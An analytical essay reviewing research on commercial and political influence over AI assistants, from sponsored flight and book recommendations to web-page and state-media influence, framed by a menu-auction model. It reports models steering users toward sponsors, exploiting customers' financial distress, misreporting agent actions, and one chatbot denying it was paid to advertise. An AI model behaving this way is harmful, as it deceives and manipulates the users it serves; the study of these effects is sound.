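Asking for a comparison table worked best, but that request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. For the ten open models, that instruction worked almost as well without the table. Nobody tested a request for a table alone, so most of the benefit may come from telling the model how to choose.

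This is still useful advice for someone buying a flight, and it worked better than changing the system prompt. GPT-4o's rate fell from 45% to 26% when the site told it to act only in the customer's interests, and was 0% when the user asked for the table and the cheapest flight. But price was the main difference between the two flights. Someone choosing a hotel or a medical treatment may not know which criterion to give. The model could also bias a table by choosing what to compare, and some users, such as a person who needs money for insulin, may not think to ask for a table of lenders.

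### Steering with messages and questions

Travel companies often earn different commissions on different hotels and airlines. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes a way to audit whether this affects an assistant's advice. One language model is given the commissions and writes a message recommending a travel package. Another model plays the traveller and rates how suitable, trustworthy, risky and urgent the offer seems, and a fixed formula turns those ratings into a decision. The same traveller then considers the package after reading only the facts.

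The commission-aware message raised acceptances by 7.7 percentage points with one model as the traveller and by 3.5 points with another. The 3.5-point increase was not statistically significant until Liu added more cases. The effect on a typical booking is probably smaller than these figures, because Liu chose cases where a message could tip the decision. Some of the increase may also come from sales language in general, since the comparison was a plain list of facts. The audit used small models and simulated travellers, so it provides little evidence about the size of the problem at real travel companies.

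An assistant can also steer people through the questions it asks before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones. Pair B is more comfortable, pair A is better in another respect, and their batteries are equally good. If the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, a user who cares most about A's advantage may truthfully answer "comfort". The assistant then recommends B, and its advice looks consistent with what the user said.

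Li tested this with simulated shoppers. GPT-6 Sol asked each shopper one question, and a separate recommender, which did not know who the sponsor was, chose a product. When the questions were neutral, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%). When Li told GPT-6 Sol that the platform would benefit from a sale but to remain helpful, none of these choices changed. When Li told it to ask about the sponsor's strength and not the rival's, the rate rose to 70%. Shoppers did worse than with neutral questions in 12 cases and better in none.

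As in the flight experiments, information about a payment had much less effect than an instruction to favour the payer. But the products were artificial, and the harmful questions came from an explicit instruction to mislead.

### Do newer models behave better?

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models in November 2026, including several released that year. They gave each model everyday choices between two options, such as a refund or a travel voucher, and recorded which one it favoured without any commercial goal. They then told it to get the customer to choose the other option. This comes closer to measuring tilt than the statistical distances in the auction designs, because it shows whether the model's advice has changed.

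Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option. The three Gemini models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, did so in 86% to 91% of replies when the system prompt stated the goal openly. GPT-6.1-sol did so in no more than 2.1% of replies, however the researchers worded the goal, so a current model can resist this kind of instruction almost completely.

Across the nine open models, the rate was 14% with no goal and 54% with one. It reached 69% when the prompt offered the model 100 points for success. That prompt also told the model to consider what the customer wanted and feared, so either the points or this instruction could explain the increase.

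Twelve models also used customers' distress or money problems to persuade them. In one case, a customer with very little money was choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The model recommended the voucher, "Considering how tight things are right now". Wu and colleagues found that models recommended the expensive option to poorer users less often. The two results are compatible because a model may be less likely to push a bad option on a poor customer but still use the customer's poverty as an argument when it does.

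*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as agents that carry out tasks such as shopping and sending email, under six kinds of pressure, including sponsorship. In these tests, Claude Opus 5 gave no misleading reports of what it had done, GPT-6 Astra gave few and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most. These results combine all six kinds of pressure, so they do not show how the models respond to sponsorship alone. They also do not count cases where an agent buys the sponsor's product and reports the purchase honestly.

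### Do people notice, and does it change what they buy?

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, gave 179 people a chatbot for tasks such as planning a trip, and for some of them it worked adverts into its answers. Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups with adverts noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertising. Some mistook the links for sources. When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, people rated the version with unlabelled adverts as more helpful and credible than the version with no adverts.

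Two of the groups saw a "Sponsored" label, but only about half of the people in them noticed it. Very few clicked on it for more information, and more people asked the chatbot about the adverts or told it to stop than clicked. *Ads That Talk Back*, by Tang, Sun and colleagues, presents the same experiment and quotes a participant who asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise and was told that it was not.

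The strongest evidence about what people choose comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of real titles, using either a search engine or a chatbot running one of five leading models. The software randomly made a fifth of the books it showed "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

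| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

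Each person's detection score is the share of the books they identified as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Labels roughly doubled the average score. People also chose sponsored books less often, but the drop was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Persuasion was less effective when hidden, but it still worked much better than listing the sponsored books first.

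The chatbots' most effective tactics seem to have been adding caveats about the other books and describing those books briefly and flatly. Users can't tell from a label on the sponsored book that the chatbot is underselling the others. OpenAI's adverts are separate from ChatGPT's answers, so they are more like the neutral listings, which had little effect.

Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted sponsors more than most in the flight experiment. In this study, the researchers explicitly told the models to persuade people, which may have left less room for the models' own tendencies. With only about 80 people per model in each condition, the experiment could also have missed moderate differences.

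Whether people ended up with worse books is less clear. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people in the persuasion groups who kept their book fell by about five percentage points. The sponsored books were chosen at random from those that matched each request, so they were probably about as suitable as the rest. A real sponsor, however, might pay most to promote a product that people would not otherwise choose.

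The participants were not spending their own money, either. They expected to receive the book, but because of a logistical problem, the researchers paid them its price instead. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) uses records of people's real browsing, searches and conversations with assistants. It reports that an assistant's mention of a brand can move people who had shown no earlier interest in the brand towards it. The study is observational, so some of these people might have found the brand anyway. The brands also may not have paid the assistant's provider, since a company can try to earn mentions by rewriting its own web pages.

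## Can influence be bought without paying the provider?

A hotel in Lisbon that wants AI assistants to recommend it can rewrite its website instead of paying their providers. This is cheap and needs nobody's permission. Marketers call it *generative engine optimisation*. It works if assistants' recommendations depend on how a seller describes a product as well as on the product itself.

### How much is a sentence worth?

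In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026), Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo measured in money how much a sentence in a product description influences a model's recommendation. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one description, and asked which product it would recommend. They then raised the price of the product with the added sentence until the model chose it only half the time. If this happened at 13% above the rival's price, the sentence was worth 13% of that price.

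Counting choices at equal prices would have hidden most of the differences. GPT-4o chose the product that had "only a few left in stock" 95% of the time when prices were equal, but a price increase of 1.6% cancelled the effect. Other sentences were worth much more. These are the results for headphones:

| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
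| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts" | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock" | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" (rival: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it") | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

A sentence can influence the model without harming the user. If 10,000 people really did choose the headphones, that is some evidence that they are good. The last row is harder to defend, because both sentences give the same fact, yet GPT-4o would still recommend the first pair at a price more than 20% higher.

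Because the figures also depend on how strongly each model reacts to price, they do not rank the models by gullibility. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet also tended to choose the headphones that experts recommended, but a small price increase changed its choice. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, kept choosing some products at more than double the rival's price because it hardly reacted to price. The experiment used only six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

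Rivals can also copy a successful sentence. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier research in which sellers used their web pages to get search assistants to promote their products and discredit competing ones. As more sellers did this, assistants recommended all the products less often. The sellers were in a prisoners' dilemma, like the steel and cloth owners, except that they paid the agent nothing.

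### What if the shopping site gains too?

Shopping sites, rather than sellers, decide the order in which products are listed. Affonso's *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a site that ranks products by quality, by what sellers pay, or by a mixture of the two. Six sellers decide how much to pay for a high rank and how aggressively to tailor their descriptions to the assistant. The assistant is a formula that gives weight to quality and low prices, but also to a high rank, badges and tailored descriptions.

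The site and the sellers learn what is profitable by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating. Consumer surplus, which here means the quality of the chosen product minus its price, changes as follows:

| Who learns to exploit the assistant | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Only the site | −27.0% |
| Only the sellers | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

When only the sellers learn, consumers gain, because better sellers have higher profit margins and can spend more on their descriptions. As long as the site ranks by quality, the descriptions mostly draw the assistant towards good products. If the site ranks by payment, the seller of a poor product can buy a prominent position, where the description also has more effect. The harm is therefore more than twice the sum of the two separate effects.

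Affonso calls this collusion, but there is no agreement for a competition authority to find. Bernheim and Whinston's manufacturers, who shared a marketing agent, had no such agreement either.

In further simulations, the sellers' tactics still helped consumers when payments determined two-thirds of the ranking. They became harmful only when the site ignored quality completely. This sharp change may depend on the settings, and the simulations used no real language model. The assistant's preference for products near the top causes most of the harm, so the provider could prevent much of it by correcting that preference.

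### Can governments influence answers by publishing?

A government can publish pages in the hope that models will train on them or find them in a search. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's output at over 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

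Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin claims, repeating them to collect 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim. The network's sites appeared in 8%, usually with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that identified it as false.

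Alyukov and colleagues got citations of the network from narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. They conclude that chatbots cite these sites because they find little else, not because Russia has manipulated the chatbots. But both explanations can be true, since someone who publishes on subjects that nobody else covers may be exploiting the gap deliberately, and the researchers accept that some gaps may be artificial. Their thirteen questions are also too few to show how often ordinary users encounter the problem.

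Developers can respond by leaving such pages out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open model whose developers excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network.

There is stronger evidence that state-controlled media affect language models, even if nobody intended it. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a large public training dataset matched Chinese state-coordinated media, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained an older open model, Llama 2, on more of this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

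For commercial models, the evidence is less direct. In 75% of comparisons, human judges rated the answer in Chinese as more favourable to China's government than the answer in English. Across 37 countries, models also tended to give more favourable answers about governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Other differences between what people write in each language could explain part of this, but the training experiment shows that state media can have such an effect. A government that already pays for newspapers to influence its own citizens gets any influence over chatbots at no extra cost.

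### Israel's contracts

In 2025 Israel hired Clock Tower X, a company run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale. According to Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025), the contract was for a campaign against antisemitism in the United States and included websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". American law requires companies doing this kind of work for foreign governments to register and disclose their contracts.

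In the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, Parscale confirmed that the campaign aimed to influence chatbots as well as search results. He said the work corrected false claims and that the company's filings disclosed it. The newspaper identified 11 websites with separate names, each with a statement that Clock Tower X ran it for Israel. It could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of them. This is only weak evidence that the campaign failed, because a page can influence an answer without being cited.

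The original contract was worth $6 million. The Intercept (2026) reported that Clock Tower X had received over $15 million through the media company Havas by May 2026. A June filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists $4.5 million a month for digital advertising from April to October, or $31.5 million in total. It gives no separate figure for chatbots.

A smaller project, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, may have had more success. It is a website that Piro, an American advertising firm, runs with Israeli money. It published more than 100 articles in under a month, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. The articles include *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026).

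When Politico's reporters asked ChatGPT and Perplexity neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism, both referred to the institute's material. Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* describes these tests and reports that over a dozen of the articles were part of a $100,000 campaign. The tests show that the assistants found the articles, but not how much their answers would have differed without them.

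The purpose is also less clear than in Parscale's case. Piro's registration lists only "strategic communications and media relations services", according to The Jerusalem Post, and the documents do not list influencing language models as a goal. Piro's co-founder told Politico that the firm was putting accurate facts on the public record. But Responsible Statecraft reported that a month earlier he had advertised the firm's ability to shape chatbots' answers about brands.

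### Governments as customers and regulators

Governments can also put pressure on providers directly. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". If a model violates these principles and the provider does not fix it, the agency can end the contract and charge the provider for removing the model. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on putting the principles into contracts.

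The order applies only to the models that agencies buy, so a provider could give civil servants an assistant with a different system prompt and leave its public assistant alone. But if meeting the terms required changes to training, it might be cheaper to change the model for everyone. The order also lets providers meet part of the neutrality requirement through disclosure, for example by showing the agency the system prompt.

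China's government uses regulation instead. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes rules that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A company cannot avoid these rules by giving up a government contract.

### Owners who change the instructions

The owner of a provider can influence its assistant without a contract or a law. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, which had told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

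In June Musk complained that Grok was repeating traditional media. In July xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI removed the instruction and apologised, blaming a faulty software update. A few lines of text can therefore quickly change an assistant's answers for all its users, though not always as the company intended.

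In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, published on Schneier on Security, a security expert and a data scientist ask whether a model might slant its political answers towards a party that pays, or towards its owner's views. Only the first would be bought influence, though a user might be unable to tell the two apart.

### Which of these are bids?

In a menu auction, the agent receives a payment that depends on its decision. Most of these cases don't meet that definition:

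| Case | Who receives money? | What does the money depend on? |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers rewrite product pages | Perhaps a marketing firm | Nothing the provider decides |
| Sellers pay for rank in Affonso's simulation | The shopping site | Rank in the site's list |
| Israel hires Clock Tower X | Clock Tower X | Carrying out a campaign |
| US agencies buy language models | The provider | Whether the model meets the contract's terms |
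| China regulates its providers | Nobody | There is no payment, only a legal duty |
| xAI changes Grok's instructions | Nobody, as far as is known | The company decides for itself |

Only the American procurement rules offer the provider money for how its model behaves. Even that offer is a crude bid, because it sets one payment for meeting a general standard instead of different payments for different answers.

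Israel's contract includes a condition, but it applies to Clock Tower X, whereas a menu auction would need one that applies to OpenAI. According to the Washington Examiner, Clock Tower X's performance is measured partly by "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches. OpenAI earns the same whether or not that sentiment moves, so the contract gives it no reason to change ChatGPT's answers.

Regulation also falls outside the model because a government, unlike a bidder in a menu auction, can punish the company with a fine or a ban for a decision the government dislikes. Threats can be cheaper than offers, because the government pays nothing when the company obeys.

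An owner's opinions fit the model as part of the agent's own preferences. If xAI's owner dislikes an answer, that raises d(s), the cost to the agent of giving it, so a sponsor who wants that answer would have to pay more.

The routes that bypass the provider could still affect an auction by limiting what bidders will pay. Suppose regular recommendations are worth $10,000 a month to a hotel, and it could get half as many by spending $2,000 a month on its website. That would leave it $3,000 better off, so it would pay the provider at most $7,000 for the full number. A provider that sold recommendations could therefore charge more if it made its assistant harder to influence from outside.

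Even a provider that sells no influence has a reason to do this, because unreliable pages make its answers worse. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it reviews cases in which Claude shows users low-quality sources and tries to make them less common.

### What is covert political influence worth?

A sponsor that changes an assistant's answers still has to change people's minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could do so in a study of 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

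Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Exposure may explain part of the difference, since the covert chatbot could argue only when a conversation turned to the policy.

AI can be very persuasive when people agree to listen. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that it beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. But Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot cannot force its users into such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence so far of similar effects outside studies.

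A small effect can still be valuable if many people use the same assistant. If 50 million voters used it, a change of 1 percentage point would amount to 500,000 people. But the experiment measured opinions on a policy, not votes, and the chatbot argued its position whenever the subject came up. A government that influences only occasional answers by publishing web pages should expect a smaller effect.

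Covert influence seems to work much better on personal decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases or emotional problems. Advisers with hidden instructions to promote a worse option shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. For purchases, 79% to 87% of people still called these advisers helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral adviser.

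The two experiments measured different things, so the gap between 1 point and 38 is not a precise comparison, but there are good reasons to expect a large difference. Someone asking which fitness tracker to buy may not have a favourite yet, while people in the political experiment already had a view for the chatbot to argue against. The shoppers were also asking about the exact decision the hidden instructions concerned, whereas the political chatbot could try to persuade people only when the policy happened to come up.

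## Whose interests does the model predict will prevail in a shared assistant?

In the protection-for-sale model, tariffs depend on who bids, how much each bidder stands to gain, and how much the government cares about the harm to everyone else. If the theory carries over to AI assistants, the same three factors should determine how far a provider tilts its answers and in whose favour.

### Two hotel chains and one assistant

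Suppose a provider chooses the tilt, x, of its assistant's answers about hotels. At x = 0, users get the answers that are best for them. A positive x favours a chain called Atlas, and a negative x favours its rival, Birch. In millions of dollars a year, Atlas gains 10x, Birch loses 8x and users together lose x². The users' loss grows faster than the tilt because swapping two similar hotels does little harm, while recommending a much worse one does a lot. The provider's welfare weight, a, is 5.

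If only Atlas bids, the provider chooses a tilt of 1, which maximises 10x − 5x². Users lose $1 million, which the provider counts as $5 million, so Atlas has to pay $5 million. Atlas gains $10 million from the tilt, so it keeps $5 million after the payment. A lone sponsor in this example gets a tilt of 5/a. If a were 50, close to Goldberg and Maggi's estimate, the tilt would be only 0.1 and users would lose $10,000.

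If Birch bids as well, the provider maximises 10x − 8x − 5x², and the tilt falls to 0.2. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, after any payments:

| | Tilt | Atlas | Birch | Users | Provider receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody bids | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Atlas bids | 1 | +5 | −8 | −1 | 5 |
| Only Birch bids | −0.8 | −8 | +3.2 | −0.64 | 3.2 |
| Both bid | 0.2 | −3 | −4.8 | −0.04 | 8.2 |

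Each chain pays for the loss its presence causes the other chain and the provider. Without Atlas, the tilt would be −0.8. Birch would gain $6.4 million and the provider would count $3.2 million of harm to users, for a joint gain of $3.2 million. At a tilt of 0.2, they jointly lose $1.8 million. Atlas therefore pays the $5 million difference, although this tilt is worth only $2 million more to it than no tilt. By the same calculation, Birch pays $3.2 million.

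Both chains would be better off if the law banned sponsorship, but neither can afford to stop bidding alone, because it would then lose $8 million. Atlas pays so much because the provider might otherwise tilt the answers towards Birch. If the provider refused to tilt them that way, Atlas would pay only $1.8 million and net $0.2 million, but Birch would still pay $3.2 million to limit its losses.

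If Atlas is the only sponsor but users can organise and make their own offer, the tilt falls only from 1 to 0.83, because the provider already counts each dollar of harm to users five times and their offer makes it count a sixth time. Organising matters much more when the provider cares little about users. If a were 0.5, the users' offer would cut the tilt from 10 to 3.3 and their loss from $100 million to about $11 million, before counting what they pay the provider.

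### Do concentrated sponsors beat diffuse users?

The theory predicts that sponsors with large stakes will prevail over users with small ones, for the reason Olson gave. Users might pay a considerable amount if they could act together. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June. Each made six choices between hypothetical plans that differed in price, whether answers contained sponsored content, and how the provider handled conversations. The choices imply that people would pay $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers.

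That is about $78 a year, or roughly 30 times the $2.50 or so that advertisers were paying per weekly ChatGPT user in early December. The comparison favors users, because people may not pay as much as their survey answers imply, and American users are probably worth more to advertisers than the worldwide average. Still, users might well outbid sponsors if they could bargain as a group.

So far, sponsors have bought space below ChatGPT's answers. There is no good evidence that they have influenced the answers themselves, so the stronger form of the prediction is untested.

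Unlike car buyers in the tariff example, each user can also buy an exemption, by subscribing to a plan without adverts. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a single provider that sets the quality, price and amount of advertising of every plan. Adverts can pay for a useful service for people who would otherwise get none, and some of these users gain. But in this model, plans with some adverts become worse than they would be without advertising. Subscribers to the best plan see no adverts but are still worse off, because their alternative is less attractive and the provider can charge them more for the same service.

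### Is tilt greatest where users can't judge the answer?

In the hotel example, the provider counts all the harm to users. A provider that cares about users only because they might leave will count only the harm they notice. If users notice a fifth of the harm, the welfare weight is effectively 1 instead of 5. Atlas, bidding alone, then gets a tilt of 5, and users lose $25 million instead of $1 million.

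The total effect also changes from a net gain to a net loss. At a tilt of 1, Atlas's gain of $10 million before payment exceeds the combined losses of Birch and the users by $1 million. At a tilt of 5, their combined losses exceed Atlas's gain by $15 million.

The theory therefore predicts the most tilt on questions where users can't check the answer, such as which insurance policy to buy. People often fail to notice tilt. When the chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' experiment tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books, only 22% of those people reported any bias, and only 15% did when the chatbots also tried to hide what they were doing. Those who did notice could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting, so the hard part was becoming suspicious at all. Bias is probably harder to spot in advice about medicines than in advice about novels.

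OpenAI's ban on adverts in sensitive conversations seems to contradict the prediction, since users may be least able to judge what they read in those conversations. OpenAI may be protecting users, or it may fear lawsuits and bad publicity. In the model, either motive would give OpenAI a higher welfare weight for those conversations.

Language models don't show the same caution when a business instructs them to favour sponsors. Phi-4-mini recommended the expensive sponsored flight in only 17% of Maier and colleagues' trials, the lowest rate of any model they tested, but it promoted payday lenders in 79%. These trials tested how models follow instructions, so they don't show what a provider would choose to sell. A proper test would compare how much one commercial assistant's answers favour its sponsors on different subjects.

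### When do sponsors cancel each other out?

The model predicts that sponsors with opposite aims will pay the provider large sums but leave its answers close to neutral. This prediction is also untested. OpenAI's count of its advertisers does not show how many bid against a direct rival, or whether they drive up one another's prices. The effect should be weaker for today's adverts, which are separate from the answers.

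*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a hopeful result for a related setting, in which several drug companies each offer doctors an AI model that favours the company's own products. If all the relevant companies take part, their biases towards particular drugs cancel out, and the average of their aims matches the doctor's. A doctor who consults all the models can then do as well as with a single unbiased model. More generally, this works if some weighted average of the companies' aims is close to what the user wants.

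Competition between companies may not protect users if the companies share a bias. Suppose someone who sleeps badly would do best to keep a regular bedtime, which nobody sells. Two pill makers each gain $10x million when the answer tilts by x towards taking pills of any brand. With a = 5, the provider maximises 20x − 5x² and chooses a tilt of 2. Users lose $4 million, four times as much as with one pill maker.

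The pill makers together pay $20 million. This only offsets the harm to users as the provider values it, so the provider is no better off than if it had refused. Sponsors who agree are therefore less profitable for a provider than sponsors who oppose each other, and a greater threat to users.

Simulations support this part of the prediction. In Affonso's simulated market, the shopping site and the sellers each benefit from exploiting the assistant's biases whatever the others do, so their efforts need not cancel out. No comparable evidence is available for a real assistant.

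### What sets a provider's welfare weight?

Grossman and Helpman's government cares about welfare partly because informed voters reward good policies. A provider has similar reasons to care about users, since they pay for subscriptions and can leave. But it may also have its own commercial interests, and the people who train its models may want them to treat users well.

OpenAI says it earns money from advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for companies and fees from developers. It could lose revenue from all of these if people stopped trusting its answers. In Ji and colleagues' model, cheaper computing also helps many users. The provider improves its service, and because adverts would interfere with this more valuable service, it shows fewer of them on plans with a moderate amount of advertising. Its total advertising revenue can still rise, because the remaining adverts are worth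 more.

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) also finds that the provider's more profitable choice is usually better for welfare. In its model, where users can leave or subscribe, this holds for the choice between showing an advert and not showing one, unless the two options bring in similar revenue. But this measure of welfare includes the provider's revenue as well as the user's benefit, so an advert that earns enough can count as good for welfare even if the user would be better off without it.

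Subscriptions may also fail to protect users where they most need it. According to Zou, people would pay more to keep human reviewers out of highly sensitive conversations than out of ordinary ones ($15.24 a month compared with $9.45), but about the same to avoid sponsored answers in both. A provider that responds only to what people will pay therefore has no extra reason to keep sponsors out of answers about illness or debt.

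A bad reputation can discipline a provider only if users learn that its answers are bad and then act on it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people found out how reliable an assistant had been over four rounds. An unhelpful assistant's success at persuading people who disagreed with it fell from 56% to 35%. On a final question, however, it still persuaded 61%, significantly more than chance would explain, even though these people knew it was often wrong and rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Real users get much less feedback than the participants did, since someone who books a mediocre hotel may never learn that there was a better one.

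People may also forgive an assistant's mistakes because they find it useful. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes early surges of enthusiasm that seemed to make people's opinion of their assistants resistant to failures. Trust also doesn't translate directly into market share. In Zou's survey, 59% of the people who ranked both ChatGPT and Claude considered Claude more trustworthy, but ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users and Claude for 7%.

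Four in five of the people Zou surveyed had tried a second assistant, so most would not find it difficult to switch. About 43% regularly used different assistants for different tasks. But someone who uses one assistant for coding and another for travel isn't comparing the two assistants' answers to the same question, and may not notice if one is biased.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, study a user whose AI agent does make such comparisons. Competing platforms each recommend something to the agent and can exaggerate how well it suits the user. If the agent keeps no record of past exaggerations, there is an equilibrium in which every platform describes its recommendation as perfect. The agent then learns nothing from the descriptions and chooses at random.

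The agent can do better by remembering how much each platform has exaggerated in the past. Learning this takes time, because the agent finds out only about the recommendations the user accepts. Suppose the user's original platform is worth 0.5 per use, a new one is worth 1, and eight others are worth nothing, although all ten claim to be perfect. Zheng and colleagues' result implies that over the first five uses, the user gets an average of at most 0.3 per use, compared with 0.5 from staying with the original platform.

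In simulations with artificial data, these records eventually made the average user better off than staying with one platform, but about a third of users were still worse off. In simulations based on Amazon products, the average user did not clearly gain. Competition may therefore do little for users who ask a question only once, such as which surgeon to choose.

Competition can even reduce the weight given to users' interests if providers compete for attention instead of accuracy. El and Zou (2025) found in *Moloch's Bargain* that optimising language models to win over audiences made them behave worse, even when they were explicitly instructed to be truthful.

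A provider that sells hotel rooms gains from tilting answers toward its own rooms, even if no one bids for the tilt. If it made the same profit as Atlas from each unit of tilt, it would choose the same tilt of 1 and keep the whole $10 million.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a similar conflict. An AI company sells other businesses access to its model while competing with them for customers, and it can give them slower or less capable service than it gives its own product. The gap in quality widens as the company earns more on each of its own sales. It narrows if the other businesses pay more for access, or if poor service would make more of them leave. The paper assumes a single supplier, so it probably overstates the problem where businesses can easily switch.

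**Trained values.** Given the same kind of instruction to favour sponsors, the models in Maier and colleagues' tests recommended the expensive flight between 17% and 81% of the time. A business that builds on another company's model may therefore find that the model won't favour sponsors at customers' expense, or that it does so too readily. A provider that trains its own model is less constrained by the model's values, because they reflect what it wanted during training and it can train the next model differently.

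None of this gives a value for *a*. A provider might also use different welfare weights for hotels, medicines and products it sells itself, whereas the basic tariff model uses a single weight for every industry.

### Can a sponsor specify what it is buying?

A steelmaker can offer one sum for a 10% tariff and another for 20%, because a tariff is a number that everyone can read. A hotel chain can't easily specify how favourable it wants an assistant's answers to be, because each of the millions of answers depends on the user's question, budget and earlier messages.

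A sponsor of the assistant's answers would also struggle to check whether the provider had kept its side of the deal. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, reports that ChatGPT matches adverts to queries that OpenAI's own system writes. Advertisers can't see those queries, and OpenAI doesn't plan to provide reports on individual prompts. The sponsor would need far more information than these advertisers get.

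Even someone who could read every answer might not recognise the tilt. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) gives the example of advice to check reviews before buying, which could be sensible guidance, a promotion for a particular review site, or both.

A sponsor can avoid some of these problems by paying only when a user books a room. It then doesn't have to say what the answer should be. As with payment per click, the provider would still earn more from some answers than from others, so the menu auction could describe the result fairly well even though nobody submitted a menu.

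### What if nobody knows what the others will pay?

In the hotel example, each chain knows what the other stands to gain and how much the provider cares about users, so Birch can work out that it should pay $3.2 million. Real advertisers rarely know this much about their rivals, and OpenAI does not publish the weight it gives to users' welfare. The direction of the model's predictions is therefore more reliable than the dollar amounts.

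Tilt could also be smaller if sponsors don't know how reluctant the provider is. The free-riding that Martimort and Stole describe might then keep the tilt below 2 with two pill makers, and close to zero with a hundred small ones that have the same total stake. If so, a few large sponsors would be a greater concern for users than many small ones.

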